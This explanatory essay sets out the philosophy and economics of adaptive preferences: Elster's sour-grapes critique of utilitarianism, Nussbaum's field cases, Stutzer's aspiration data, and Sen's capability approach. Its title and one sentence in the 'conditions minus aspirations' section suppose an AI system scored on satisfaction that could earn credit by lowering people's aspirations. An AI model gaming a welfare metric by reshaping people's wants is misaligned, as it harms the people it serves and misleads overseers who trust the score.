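# Adaptive preferences: why satisfaction can be high where lives are poor, and how an AI could exploit it

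## What is an adaptive preference, and what does a satisfaction measure record?

An adaptive preference is a desire or ranking that a person has because better options are, or seem, out of reach. The idea matters to philosophers, economists and policymakers because many measures of how well people live rely on what people want or how satisfied they are, and both can shift to fit bad circumstances. The standard example is Aesop's fable in which a hungry fox jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them, and walks off saying they were unripe anyway. He ranks the grapes lower only because he couldn't get them.

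In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first printed in 1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that test, a rule that kept the fox away from the grapes would deprive him of nothing he wants, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion is a poor justification for the rule.

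One human case is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't complain or protest. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She saw this too as just how things were, and she "didn't waste time yearning for another way".

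Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay; Nussbaum does not report that she once did and then gave up on it. The fox had a desire and dropped it. The definition above covers both cases, because in each the desire is absent because there is no prospect of satisfying it. It excludes some similar cases, such as the orphan brought up as a monk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. He is free to leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life is like. His choice may be a bad guide to what would be good for him, but his preference is not adaptive in the sense used here, since both jobs are open to him.

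Some writers use the term more broadly. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, applies it to any case in which people's assessment of their own well-being doesn't match their objective situation. That would include someone whose wants haven't changed but who now gives survey interviewers more cheerful answers. It helps to distinguish changes in what people want from changes in how they answer, since they distort different measures.

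### Three families of measure

A satisfaction-based measure is any measure of welfare that counts only fulfilled desires, pleasant feeling or reported satisfaction.

Welfare economists mostly count fulfilled desires. On their view, a person is well off to the degree that the world is as she wants it to be, whatever she feels. If a mother wants her son to be safe abroad and he is safe, her desire is fulfilled even if she never finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dominance of this view to a practical difficulty. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe a choice, so economists began to infer preferences from choices and to value their satisfaction in money. Paul Samuelson and others went further, treating a preference as nothing more than the choice that "reveals" it. Nussbaum objects that this leaves no way to talk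 about wishes that never lead to action. Nobody ever offered Jayamma equal pay, for example, so she made no choice from which an economist could learn whether she wanted it.

Hedonists measure well-being by pleasant feeling. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought a pleasure's value depended on its duration and intensity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later led a team that tried to measure something similar. Kahneman (2008) recounts in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* that the team asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and report what they felt during each episode. A woman's "experienced happiness" was the average quality of those feelings over the day.

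Psychologists and government statisticians more often ask for life satisfaction, a person's own rating of her life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, reports that close to 90% of its members collect such ratings in nationally representative household surveys. Its guidelines (OECD 2025) distinguish life evaluation from affect (feelings and emotional states) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose), and present all three as a complement to objective measures. So a government can collect life satisfaction data without believing that welfare is life satisfaction, and adaptive preferences are a much more serious problem for someone who does believe it.

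The families may be less distinct than they look. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper on the Happier Lives Institute's site, argues that the view that welfare is life satisfaction is a kind of desire theory, one that counts people's desires about their lives as a whole. Even if that is right, purchase records, a diary of feelings and a single rating out of ten are different data, and each can change while the others don't.

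The families share a deference to the person whose life it is. Nussbaum, although a critic, acknowledges that welfare measures built on preferences come from respect for people and their choices, and from a reluctance to impose something alien on them or to treat the desires of different people unequally. The main rival is an objective list theory, on which certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call such lists élitist.

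That charge is weaker than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of what is good for someone has no direct moral implications, so a very demanding theory can be combined with a strict ban on interfering in people's lives. Someone can believe that Jayamma would be better off with equal pay without believing that anybody should make her ask for it. That still leaves the question of who draws up the list, which is a large part of why satisfaction-based measures remain influential.

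### Conditions minus aspirations

The simplest formal statement of the problem is this:

satisfaction = conditions − aspiration level

A person's conditions are what she has, and her aspiration level is the standard of living or achievement against which she judges them. In a simple model, satisfaction is conditions minus aspirations, measured on the same scale. If her conditions are at 5 and her aspirations at 4, her satisfaction is 1. A better house that raises her conditions to 7 would raise her satisfaction to 3. If she stays in the old house and her aspirations fall to 2, her satisfaction also rises to 3. An observer who sees only the satisfaction score cannot tell which happened, and an official or an AI system judged by that score alone would get the same credit either way.

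The equation also allows satisfaction to fall while life improves. Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, protected their food from flies and petitioned the local government for water and electricity. They were much more discontented, yet they were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum relied on conversations and had no satisfaction scores from before and after, but the women's reports fit a case in which conditions improved a little and aspirations rose a lot.

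Economists and psychologists know the general idea as aspiration level theory. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, tested it on 4,462 residents of Switzerland, whom interviewers had asked in the early 1990s to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and to name the monthly household income they would call "sufficient". Leaving aside the terms for age, health, household and so on, he estimated

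life satisfaction = α + β ln(income) + γ ln(sufficient income)

If β and γ are equal in size and opposite in sign, the last two terms equal β times the difference between the logarithms, so only the ratio of actual to aspired income matters. Stutzer found roughly this. With actual income held fixed, people whose "sufficient" figure was twice as high were 0.266 points less satisfied, and a doubling of income roughly offset the difference. He could not reject the hypothesis that income affects satisfaction only through the gap between actual and aspired income.

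This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Unhappy people may name higher sums because they hope money would help, and a neurotic temperament could cause both low satisfaction and high aspirations. When Stutzer dropped the 137 least satisfied respondents, the effect became smaller but remained. He also tried to isolate the causal effect of aspirations by using the average income of a person's community and its share of rich residents. Those estimates were imprecise, except in a version that assumed only the gap between aspirations and income matters. Experiments avoid some of these problems, and McBride (2009) found in the laboratory that expectations and comparisons with other subjects significantly affected how satisfied people said they were. However, receiving payments in a laboratory is very different from living at a brick kiln.

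The equation is a simplification. It treats conditions as a single quantity, although food, health and freedom have no common unit. It also wrongly treats conditions and aspirations as independent. In the Swiss data, a 10% higher income went with aspirations about 4.2% higher, so rising aspirations offset part of the gain from extra money. People who had once been better off seemed to adapt less to their new situation than people whose finances had improved. If that holds generally, someone who falls into poverty will not soon be content with it, though this tells us little about someone who has always been poor. Higher aspirations can also help to improve conditions, as when the women in Andhra Pradesh began to wash more and to petition for water once they expected more.

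Kahneman once relied on a similar idea and abandoned it, which is a further reason for caution. His wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, was convinced that Californians are happier than most other Americans, although they don't report higher life satisfaction. He supposed that they feel better but hold their lives to a higher standard. He called this the aspiration treadmill, to distinguish it from the hedonic treadmill, in which the feelings themselves fade. If he was right, circumstances should affect people's feelings over a day more than their ratings of their lives. The data showed the opposite. Teachers in top-rated and inferior schools differed more in their satisfaction with their work than in how they felt while doing it, and income, marital status and education also influenced satisfaction more than feelings. He also cites a sample of over 130,000 people in 126 countries, in which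 life satisfaction had a correlation above 0.40 with the GDP of a person's country. People everywhere seem to judge their lives partly by a common standard. Their aspirations may still adapt to their circumstances, but evidently not enough to cancel out differences in conditions as large as those between countries.

### Wants, feelings and answers

A person can adapt to bad conditions in what she wants, what she feels, or how she uses the answer scale. For example, a woman might draw foul water from the only well in her village.

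Suppose first that she stops wanting clean water. She now has one fewer unfulfilled desire, so her score on a measure of desire fulfilment goes up. Her life satisfaction will probably rise too, because she now judges her life by a lower standard. Her feelings need not improve, because the water tastes as bad as before.

If the taste instead stops bothering her, she has undergone hedonic adaptation, in which the emotional effect of a change in circumstances fades over time. A measure of pleasant feeling will show an improvement, but a measure of fulfilled desires should not, because she wants clean water as much as before and would still walk a mile for it.

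In another version, her wants and feelings stay the same, but she uses the answer scale differently. She once took a 10 to mean a life like her cousin's in the city. Now she takes it to mean the best life anyone in the village has, so she gives a 6 to the life she used to rate 4. This is a scale shift, and it affects only self-reported measures, namely life satisfaction and reported feelings. Her choices don't change, so if somebody opened a clean tap, she would use it. Researchers have devised tests for such shifts, which are relevant to whether a favourable answer can hide a bad condition. The OECD accepts that people use answer scales differently but doesn't consider this a reason to discard the data, and it describes a research consensus that the data are meaningful for policy. Stable differences between people are an easier problem, though, than a scale that moves with one person's circumstances,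 because the resulting error can look just like a change in her life.

Evidence of one kind of adaptation is therefore not evidence of the others. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), note that pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction can move in different directions in the same person. People whose spirits largely recover after they lose the use of their legs may still want to walk.

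### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case against satisfaction-based measures runs as follows:

1. People in bad conditions adapt: their wants, their feelings or their use of the answer scale shift towards what they can get.
2. People who have adapted score high on satisfaction-based measures.
3. Some of these people live badly. They lack things such as food, health, schooling or freedom.
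4. So the score is not their welfare.

Step 1 is a factual claim that depends on whether people get used to poverty. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real, but she warns against seeing them where there are none. She quotes the development scholar David Clark's view that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because someone may adapt a little and still be miserable. Whether step 2 holds also depends on which measure we mean. We can test it by asking whether a favourable answer can hide a bad condition. For that question, it matters most whether people's feelings have really changed or they are just using the scale differently.

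Much of the philosophical dispute is about step 3. To say that a contented person lives badly, we need a standard of living well other than contentment, and a convinced hedonist will not accept one. Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging lives by capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do and be various things. Even with that standard, we have to ask when contentment is a sign of harm and when it is a reasonable adjustment. Someone who gives up the hope of becoming a concert pianist at fifty, for example, has not obviously come to harm.

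Step 4 is the conclusion, and how much it rules out depends on what people use the score for. A single clear case is enough to refute a utilitarian who identifies welfare with satisfied wants, which is why Elster could start from a fox. But it proves little against a statistical office that uses life satisfaction as one indicator among several. To judge that use, we need to know how often and by how much the score misleads, and whether we can repair satisfaction measures or should replace them.

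## Why did Elster think that sour grapes undermine utilitarianism?

Elster first made his case in a 1982 essay on "utilitarianism and the genesis of wants", and reworked it for a book a year later. In both versions of *Sour grapes*, he asks why the satisfaction of people's wants should determine what is just, when the wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". If people adjust their aspirations to what is possible for them, then whoever controls what is possible also influences the wants that a utilitarian will use to judge the result.

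He puts the question to every kind of utilitarian. Utilitarians disagree about whether to judge single acts or general rules, whether to add up welfare across people or average it, and whether to measure how strongly people want things (cardinal utilitarianism) or only the order in which they rank them (ordinal utilitarianism). These disputes all concern what to do with wants once we have them, so a utilitarian can't meet the objection by changing positions on any of them.

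Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to lower a vine so that a fox can reach the grapes he wants. He will eat them if she lowers it and stop wanting them if she doesn't, so either way he will have no frustrated desire. Lowering the vine takes work, so a utilitarian who aims to minimize frustration should tell her to leave it. The utilitarian might reply that she should lower it because a fulfilled desire is better than no desire, but that would also give us a reason to create cravings in people just so that we can satisfy them.

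In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that if preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so a utilitarian has no reason to choose one policy over another. The second is that it seems intuitively wrong to count satisfying an adapted preference as a success. The first objection is less serious in practice, since hardly anyone adapts to everything. The second is harder to dismiss, but it needs an account of what is wrong with the fox's preference.

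### How the fox changes his mind

Elster's explanation draws on the psychology of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash. It is unpleasant to want something you believe you can't have. The fox can't lower the vine, but his discomfort also goes away if he stops wanting the grapes, so he comes to rank them lower. Elster attributes this change to a "drive", a causal process that the fox neither chooses nor notices.

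Elster thinks the process has recognizable effects. The person typically downgrades what he can't have, instead of finding more to like in what he can. He also tends to downgrade it more than he needs to. The fox only has to stop minding that the grapes are out of reach to be at peace, but he comes to despise them.

Both traces are hard to use as evidence. Mongin (1991) points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero. It describes only how options compare, so a fox who now thinks less of grapes looks just like a fox who now thinks more of blackberries. Mongin thinks researchers might be able to check the claim about overshooting by observation, and regrets that Elster never proposed a test.

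People can also come to want what they can't have. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive and gives the example of a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris. Mongin thinks this man is a poor counterpart to the fox. The fox's preference depends on what he can get, but the man can always go to the other city, so his options stay the same and only his location changes. A better counterpart is someone who thinks the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence.

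### People who resemble the fox

Much of Elster's argument consists in separating the fox from other people whose wants, beliefs or options change in similar ways.

A runner whose knees give out may teach herself to love swimming. Her wants, like the fox's, change because of what she can't do, but she changes them on purpose. Elster calls this character planning, and Stoic and Buddhist philosophies are the standard models of it. He thinks it is compatible with autonomy and may even promote it. In an epigraph to the chapter *Sour grapes*, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm writes that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire and not by deceiving himself about the grapes. The earlier definition of an adaptive preference also covers the runner, since her preferences changed because she can no longer run, but Elster reserves the term for the unconscious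 process.

Preferences can also change through learning. Someone who tries city life and comes to prefer it may simply know more about it. If she later has to go back to her village, she should still prefer the city, because she keeps what she learned. If her preference was only a response to her options, it should reverse when they do. Reversal is therefore a useful sign of adaptation, but its absence doesn't prove learning, because habits can be just as hard to reverse. Mongin mentions a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back to the countryside out of nostalgia. He may be well informed about both lives, or he may be closer to an addict. Elster uses the idea of a self divided against itself to tell habit from learning, which Mongin finds relevant but sketchy.

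The women in Andhra Pradesh look more like learners, since they would not have chosen to return to their earlier contentment. Nobody tested this by taking the improvements away to see whether their old attitudes came back, and it would be wrong to do so.

Precommitment leaves the wants alone and changes the options. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will tempt him, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In practice, people often change both their options and their wants. Someone who marries deliberately gives up certain options, and may then lose the desire for them without having intended to. Mongin also discusses a soldier who asks to go to the front. He may only want to be where he has to fight. But if he also hopes that combat will make him braver, he is using an unconscious process to carry out a conscious plan. Such a soldier may end up far more indifferent to danger than he needs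 to be, but his case mixes adaptation with planning, so it can't show whether only adaptation overshoots.

In manipulation, somebody else changes a person's preferences. A factory owner might run a campaign to persuade his workers that they don't really want higher pay, whereas no one persuaded the fox that he didn't want the grapes. Elster's general view of explanation gives a reason not to assume that all resignation among the poor is the work of those who profit from it. He holds that the benefits of a social arrangement don't explain why it exists unless someone can show the mechanism that connects them. The owner of Jayamma's kiln profits from her failure to complain, but she could have resigned herself without any help from him.

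The last of these cases is rationalization, in which a person changes his beliefs and keeps his desires. A violinist whom an orchestra turns down may tell herself that the jury was biased, and want the job as much as ever. Or she may stop wanting to play in an orchestra. Only the loss of desire is an adaptive preference. By this standard, Aesop's fox is an awkward example of an adaptive preference, because he says that the grapes are unripe, which is a belief, and he presumably still likes ripe ones. Elster has to read the fable as a story about a change in preferences.

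The difference matters because a common defence of utilitarianism is to count only the wants people would have if they were well informed. This works for the fox in the fable, who would discover his mistake if we handed him a grape. It works less well for the violinist who has lost interest, because she may know exactly what orchestral life is like and still not want it.

### Two tests and the Industrial Revolution

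Elster also looked for formal tests that would let us recognize an autonomous preference without reading anyone's mind. His two tests compare what a person wants with what she can get.

On one test, we may presume that a person's wants are autonomous if she can't have what she would like most, because her wants then haven't simply shrunk to fit her situation. The presumption can be wrong, since a woman may long for an impossible career and still have resigned herself to her husband's temper. And someone whose favourite option happens to be available need not have adapted to anything.

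The other test, which Elster put forward more tentatively, forbids certain reversals. Let P₁ stand for a person's strict preferences when she faces one set of options, and P₂ for her strict preferences when she faces another. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no pair of options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A fox who preferred grapes to blackberries may become indifferent between them once he can't reach the grapes. Indifference would be enough to spare him any frustration. If he comes to prefer blackberries, he has adjusted more than he needed to, and Elster associates this overshooting with the unconscious drive.

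Elster applied these ideas to the Industrial Revolution. As Mongin reconstructs the example, it involves three states of society: pre-industrial life (x), the industrial society that people got (y), and a fairer industrial society that they didn't get (z). The invented numbers below illustrate the structure of the argument by giving the value people place on each state before and after industrialization.

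| State of society | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial life (x) | 5 | 2 |
| Industrial society as it was (y) | 3 | 4 |
| A fairer industrial society (z) | 4 | 8 |

Before industrialization, people live in state x and value it at 5. Afterwards they live in y and value it at 4, so their satisfaction has fallen. Yet they wouldn't go back, because they now value x at only 2. They are discontented because they can imagine z, a fairer industrial society. If z had never occurred to them, they might have valued y at 6.

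A cardinal utilitarian who compares people's satisfaction before and after industrialization must conclude that it made things worse. An ordinal utilitarian has one ranking from before, which puts the earlier life above the later one, and one from after, which reverses that order, but his theory gives him no way to choose between them. Elster thinks the change in preferences was a step towards autonomy, because people had liked best the only life they could have and now wanted something better than they had. He doesn't think their frustration is a good reason to prefer the earlier state.

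The example is a thought experiment, not a finding about how satisfied anyone was in the eighteenth century. It is meant to show that satisfaction and autonomy do not always occur together, so it only needs to describe a coherent possibility. But Mongin raises two difficulties with it.

One problem is that filling in the table requires pre-industrial villagers to have a view about an industrial society that nobody had seen, and industrial workers to have a view about a fairer one that didn't exist. Mongin allows that Elster may be entitled to assume they could form these views in this case, but finds no general guidance on when people can evaluate what is merely logically possible. Ordinary utilitarianism requires only the 5 and the 4, which people could in principle report from their own lives, so a survey for it would be easier to design.

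The other difficulty is more damaging to Elster's tests, because they give conflicting results for his own main example. After industrialization, people want z and can't have it, so they pass the test under which preferences are presumed autonomous when the best option is out of reach. But they used to prefer x to y and now prefer y to x, which the ban on reversals rules out. Elster could reply that people learned what industrial life was like, and that learning can legitimately reverse a preference. That seems right, but it means we have to know why a preference reversed before we can say whether the reversal is a bad sign, and the tests were meant to help us find out why.

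### Origins, not living conditions

Elster objects to how the preference arose. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes this as an objection about autonomy and treats Sen and Nussbaum's capability objection as a separate one. Either objection can easily apply without the other. A millionaire who fails to get into an exclusive club, and then finds that he never much cared for it, has adapted just as the fox did, although he lives very well. A hermit who knowingly chose poverty may lack many things, but his desires are not sour grapes.

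Elster can therefore criticize utilitarianism without relying on a list of what people need, which appeals to anyone who finds such lists élitist. But he has to say what autonomy is and why the fox lacks it. La Fontaine, whose version of the fable Elster prints at the head of the chapter, ends by asking whether calling the grapes sour wasn't better than complaining, and some philosophers think it was.

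### Colburn on covert influence

Elster admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of autonomy. After rejecting several, he treated it as "a mere residual", whatever is left once we remove the desires that bad mechanisms have produced. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. Adaptation is supposed to be a bad mechanism because it undermines autonomy, but autonomy is defined as the absence of bad mechanisms.

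The same gap makes it hard to say how the fox differs from the runner who takes up swimming. Colburn finds three suggestions in Elster's text and argues that none works as it stands. Elster writes that adaptation is purely causal, whereas people shape their characters through conscious strategies. But deliberate planning has causes too, unless it is somehow exempt from the laws of nature. Elster also writes that adaptation is unconscious. But most of the ways we come to want things, including food and sleep, are unconscious too, and an ideal of autonomy that condemned them would be strange.

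The third suggestion is that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas the planner shapes hers to fit her "meta-preferences", her preferences about what to prefer. Colburn takes this suggestion most seriously, because it resembles a well-known theory on which people are autonomous when they endorse their own desires on reflection. He objects to it with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, the theory implies that she has become more autonomous. Most of us would say she has become less so. Her wish to be obedient may itself be a case of sour grapes, if she formed it because her society had no place for an independent woman.

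Colburn thinks a person is autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She needn't have thought it through. A gifted pianist who becomes a geneticist may never have weighed music against curing cancer, but she knew her alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked. A person must also be independent, and she isn't if the influence on her is covert. Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains her preference only as long as she doesn't know about it.

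Elster borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience start to want ice cream. They assume they want it because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may disown the desire, or they may keep it because they can think of other reasons to have ice cream. Either way, the advertisements no longer fully explain a desire they sincerely hold. Crisp thinks ordinary advertising often works similarly. Customers buy a cosmetic called Pongo Peach because the advertising links it to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the company asked them outright whether they had a sense of adventure and should therefore buy its make-up, they would laugh.

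The fox's preference is covert in this sense because he can't think "I consider these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on considering them sour for that reason. The runner's switch to swimming isn't covert, since the runner can think "I took up swimming because my knees gave out" and carry on swimming. Hunger isn't covert either, even though nobody consciously produces it, because learning how it works doesn't make it go away.

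This avoids the circularity by explaining what is wrong with adaptation without first assuming that it is wrong. It also gives a principled way to distinguish adaptation from character planning, and shows what the fox has in common with the victim of a subliminal advertisement, even though the fox has no advertiser. In practice, it suggests asking whether a preference would survive if the person learned where it came from.

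That question isn't always easy to answer. Someone who learns the origin of her preference can look for other reasons to keep it, as the people in the cinema can. If a woman hears that she stopped wanting equal pay because she had no chance of getting it, she may reply that she values harmony at work. She could be giving a reason of her own or protecting herself from the same discomfort as before, and an interviewer would struggle to tell which.

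Colburn also claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. His notes to the published version of *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* mention some hard cases, such as a person who fails to reform her own character and knowingly puts herself in the hands of an expert in covert persuasion. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about people who consciously stamp out their desires because their options have become very narrow. He calls this self-abnegation, and doubts that Elster can distinguish it from character planning. Being conscious of the process doesn't obviously make it benign, since a prisoner might train himself to stop missing his children while knowing exactly what he is doing and why.

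Colburn grants that something may be wrong with a person's situation even without covert influence. This matters for the case against satisfaction-based measures, because openly adapted wants distort the score just as much as covertly adapted ones. Jayamma, for example, may have fully understood her position. If so, her resignation passes Colburn's test even though the kiln underpays her.

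## What did Sen and Nussbaum say about people who are content with little?

We can judge Jayamma's situation by looking at her wages, without knowing how she came to accept them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took this approach, and Nussbaum followed him. Both argue that someone who lacks food, health or freedom is badly off however she feels about it.

### What a cheerful temper costs

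Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, considers how to divide money between a disabled man and a healthy woman. He supposes the man gets half as much utility (happiness or fulfilled desire) as the woman from any given income.

Some invented figures show how different rules would treat him. Say there are 90 pounds a week to divide. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her income, so each extra pound does her a little less good than the one before, and his utility is half the logarithm of his. A utilitarian wants the largest total, and reaches it when an extra pound would do equal good to either of them:

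1 / (her income) = ½ × 1 / (his income)

She therefore gets 60 pounds and he gets 30, so he has less money as well as getting less out of each pound.

A rule called leximin gives priority to whoever has the least utility. Here it makes their utilities equal by giving him 81 pounds and her 9. The philosopher John Rawls compares people's "primary goods", such as rights and income, instead of their utility. His rule would give them 45 pounds each because it doesn't account for disability.

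Suppose the man is contented. Perhaps he has a jolly disposition, expects a reward after death, or has low aspirations and is delighted whenever he sees a rainbow. This adds a fixed amount to his utility, just enough to make him as happy as she is when they have 45 pounds each. An extra pound still does him only half as much good as it would do her.

| Rule | His share if discontented | His share if contented |
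|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 30 | 30 |
| Priority to the lowest utility (leximin) | 81 | 45 |
| Rawls's primary goods | 45 | 45 |

Because he is cheerful, he gets 36 pounds a week less under the only rule that favoured him, and he is no more able to get about than before. If we still think he should have help with his disability, the reason can't be that he is unhappy or that he has less money than other people. Sen suggests the reason is that he lacks "basic capabilities", the ability to do certain basic things, in this case moving around.

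The argument relies on our reaction to the case. Someone who thinks a contented man needs no help can accept every figure in the table and still reject the conclusion. Elster would care whether the man adapted to his disability or was born cheerful, but this argument requires only that he is content and still disabled.

### Two charges against utility

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks us to imagine someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Elster would call this manipulation rather than sour grapes. Whatever the source of his satisfaction, the man is still ill, and a measure of his happiness neglects his physical condition. On this view, happiness is only one of the things that make a life go well.

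The other charge is that utility leaves out people's own considered judgements. Being happy isn't the same as valuing what one has. A deaf musician can say without contradiction that she still values hearing but has learned to be happy without it. Wanting is closer to valuing but still different. We usually want things because we value them, and it would be odd to say we value something because we want it. What people want also depends on how much hope they have. The "hopeless destitute" and the "tamed housewife", as Sen calls them, may not dare to want much, although they value what they lack as much as before. If we judge their well-being by whether their desires are fulfilled, we wrongly conclude that they place little value on food or freedom, when they have only lost hope of getting them.

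These charges should persuade different people. We can accept the charge about physical condition only if we agree that illness is bad even for people who don't mind it. The charge about judgement appeals to what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection". Many defenders of desire theories already want to count only well-informed desires, so they could accept much of this charge. But it doesn't apply to people whose considered judgements have adapted too. If Jayamma thought hard about her wages and concluded that men deserve more, her reflection would give us no reason to call her badly off.

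Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses a real version of this problem. Observers had often reported that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars inferred that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such a society. Sen gives several reasons to resist this inference. Women's perceptions vary even within traditional societies, and they can change quickly when women take paid work or when politicians take up the position of women. A woman's lack of interest in her own welfare, combined with great concern for her family's, also helps an unequal division of food and medical care to last, because she comes to think the division legitimate and becomes an "implicit accomplice" in it. And undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she has any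 idea of her own welfare. The harm can be fatal. If India had had as many women per man as Africa, about 30 million more women would have been alive there.

Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her success as an agent, since people have goals besides their own good. A mother who gives the best food to her sons may achieve her goal and go hungry as a result. If we judged her well-being by the goals she achieved, she would appear to be doing well.

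Sen thinks it makes good sense for someone with no prospects to take pleasure in small mercies, because doing so protects her from disappointment. He also thinks researchers should study how people see their own position, since these perceptions help to explain why unequal arrangements survive. But he objects to using them as a measure of how well people live.

### Functionings and capabilities

Sen thinks that what people own is a better guide to how well they live than their satisfaction, but that goods are only a means to a life, and the same goods do more for some people than for others. He proposes looking at functionings, the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in the life of the community. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A bicycle, for example, gives most adults the capability to travel a few miles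 quickly, but it doesn't give that capability to someone who can't use her legs.

Sen compares two poor men, A and B. A has the higher income and eats more, but he is more undernourished than B because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen doesn't say in the lecture how satisfied they are. Suppose that each rates his life at 7 out of 10, that A eats 2,600 calories a day and needs 3,000, and that B eats 2,100 and needs 2,000. A is better off by income, and they are equal by life satisfaction. B is better off by nourishment, which is the comparison a doctor would need to decide whom to treat first.

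A third person, C, is as undernourished as A because she is on a religious fast. She has plenty of food and could stop fasting at any time. A and C have the same poor functioning, but only C has the capability to be well nourished. This difference matters if we care about people's freedom to live as they choose. Clark (2005), in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, notes that Sen came to give capabilities priority over functionings. Capabilities are harder to observe, however. A doctor can weigh A and C, but has to ask further questions to find out which of them could eat more.

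The approach also explains why the poor in rich countries may need more money than the poor elsewhere. Adam Smith observed that local custom determines what clothes and shoes a person needs to appear in public without shame. The capability is the same everywhere, but it costs more where everyone else dresses well. Sen can therefore treat poverty as an absolute lack of capabilities while accepting that the income people need to escape it varies between societies.

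### The women before and after

Nussbaum agrees that the women she met in India were badly off before they complained about it. Some of their lives changed, so she could ask them what they thought afterwards, which Sen couldn't do with his imaginary figures.

One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of what women have to put up with once they leave their own family for their husband's. She didn't yet see it as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left him, and a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an organisation of poor working women, helped her earn her own living. The women of Andhra Pradesh also came to see their lives differently after the government programme reached them. There was no such change for Jayamma, since the kiln went on paying women less.

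Nussbaum uses the fact that the change goes in one direction. The women of Andhra Pradesh knew both ways of life and preferred the new one, which is some reason to trust their later view over their earlier one. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The women were also more discontented than before, so their satisfaction and their considered judgement moved in opposite directions, as the charge about people's own judgements would lead us to expect. An official who relied on satisfaction scores might therefore have cancelled the programme.

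Still, we shouldn't rely too much on people not wanting to go back. The programme aimed to change how the women thought, and converts to a strict religious sect may say just as sincerely that they would never return to their old lives. To know which converts to believe, we need some other reason to think the new life is better. Clean water is obviously better, but that reason doesn't depend on what the women said.

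Nussbaum therefore treats such testimony as supporting evidence and relies mainly on a list of ten "central human capabilities" that every society should secure for its members. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Vasanti's husband denied her bodily integrity, and the women of Andhra Pradesh lacked what they needed for bodily health. Jayamma had little control over her material environment at the kiln or at home.

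Nussbaum acknowledges that women throughout history have not wanted many of these things for themselves. Partly to avoid the charge of paternalism, she asks governments to provide capabilities and leaves people free not to use them. A woman who has the right to equal pay can decide not to insist on it. But "choice" on her list involves critical reasoning, and she concedes that many people don't reason critically about their lives. So if Jayamma accepted lower wages out of habit, it isn't clear that Nussbaum would consider this a choice.

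### No earlier desire to give up

Unlike Elster's fox, the women of Andhra Pradesh may never have wanted clean water enough to miss it. If so, they had no frustrated desire to get rid of, so cognitive dissonance can't explain their contentment. A lifetime of habit and a lack of information would be enough to explain it.

Nussbaum also relies on a standard of living well, which Elster avoided. According to LibreTexts, her *Women and Human Development* (2000) counts preferences as adaptive when people don't want items on her list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. This includes a woman who has never thought of going to school because girls in her village don't, but not the millionaire who stops caring about an exclusive club that rejected him, since no item on the list requires joining one.

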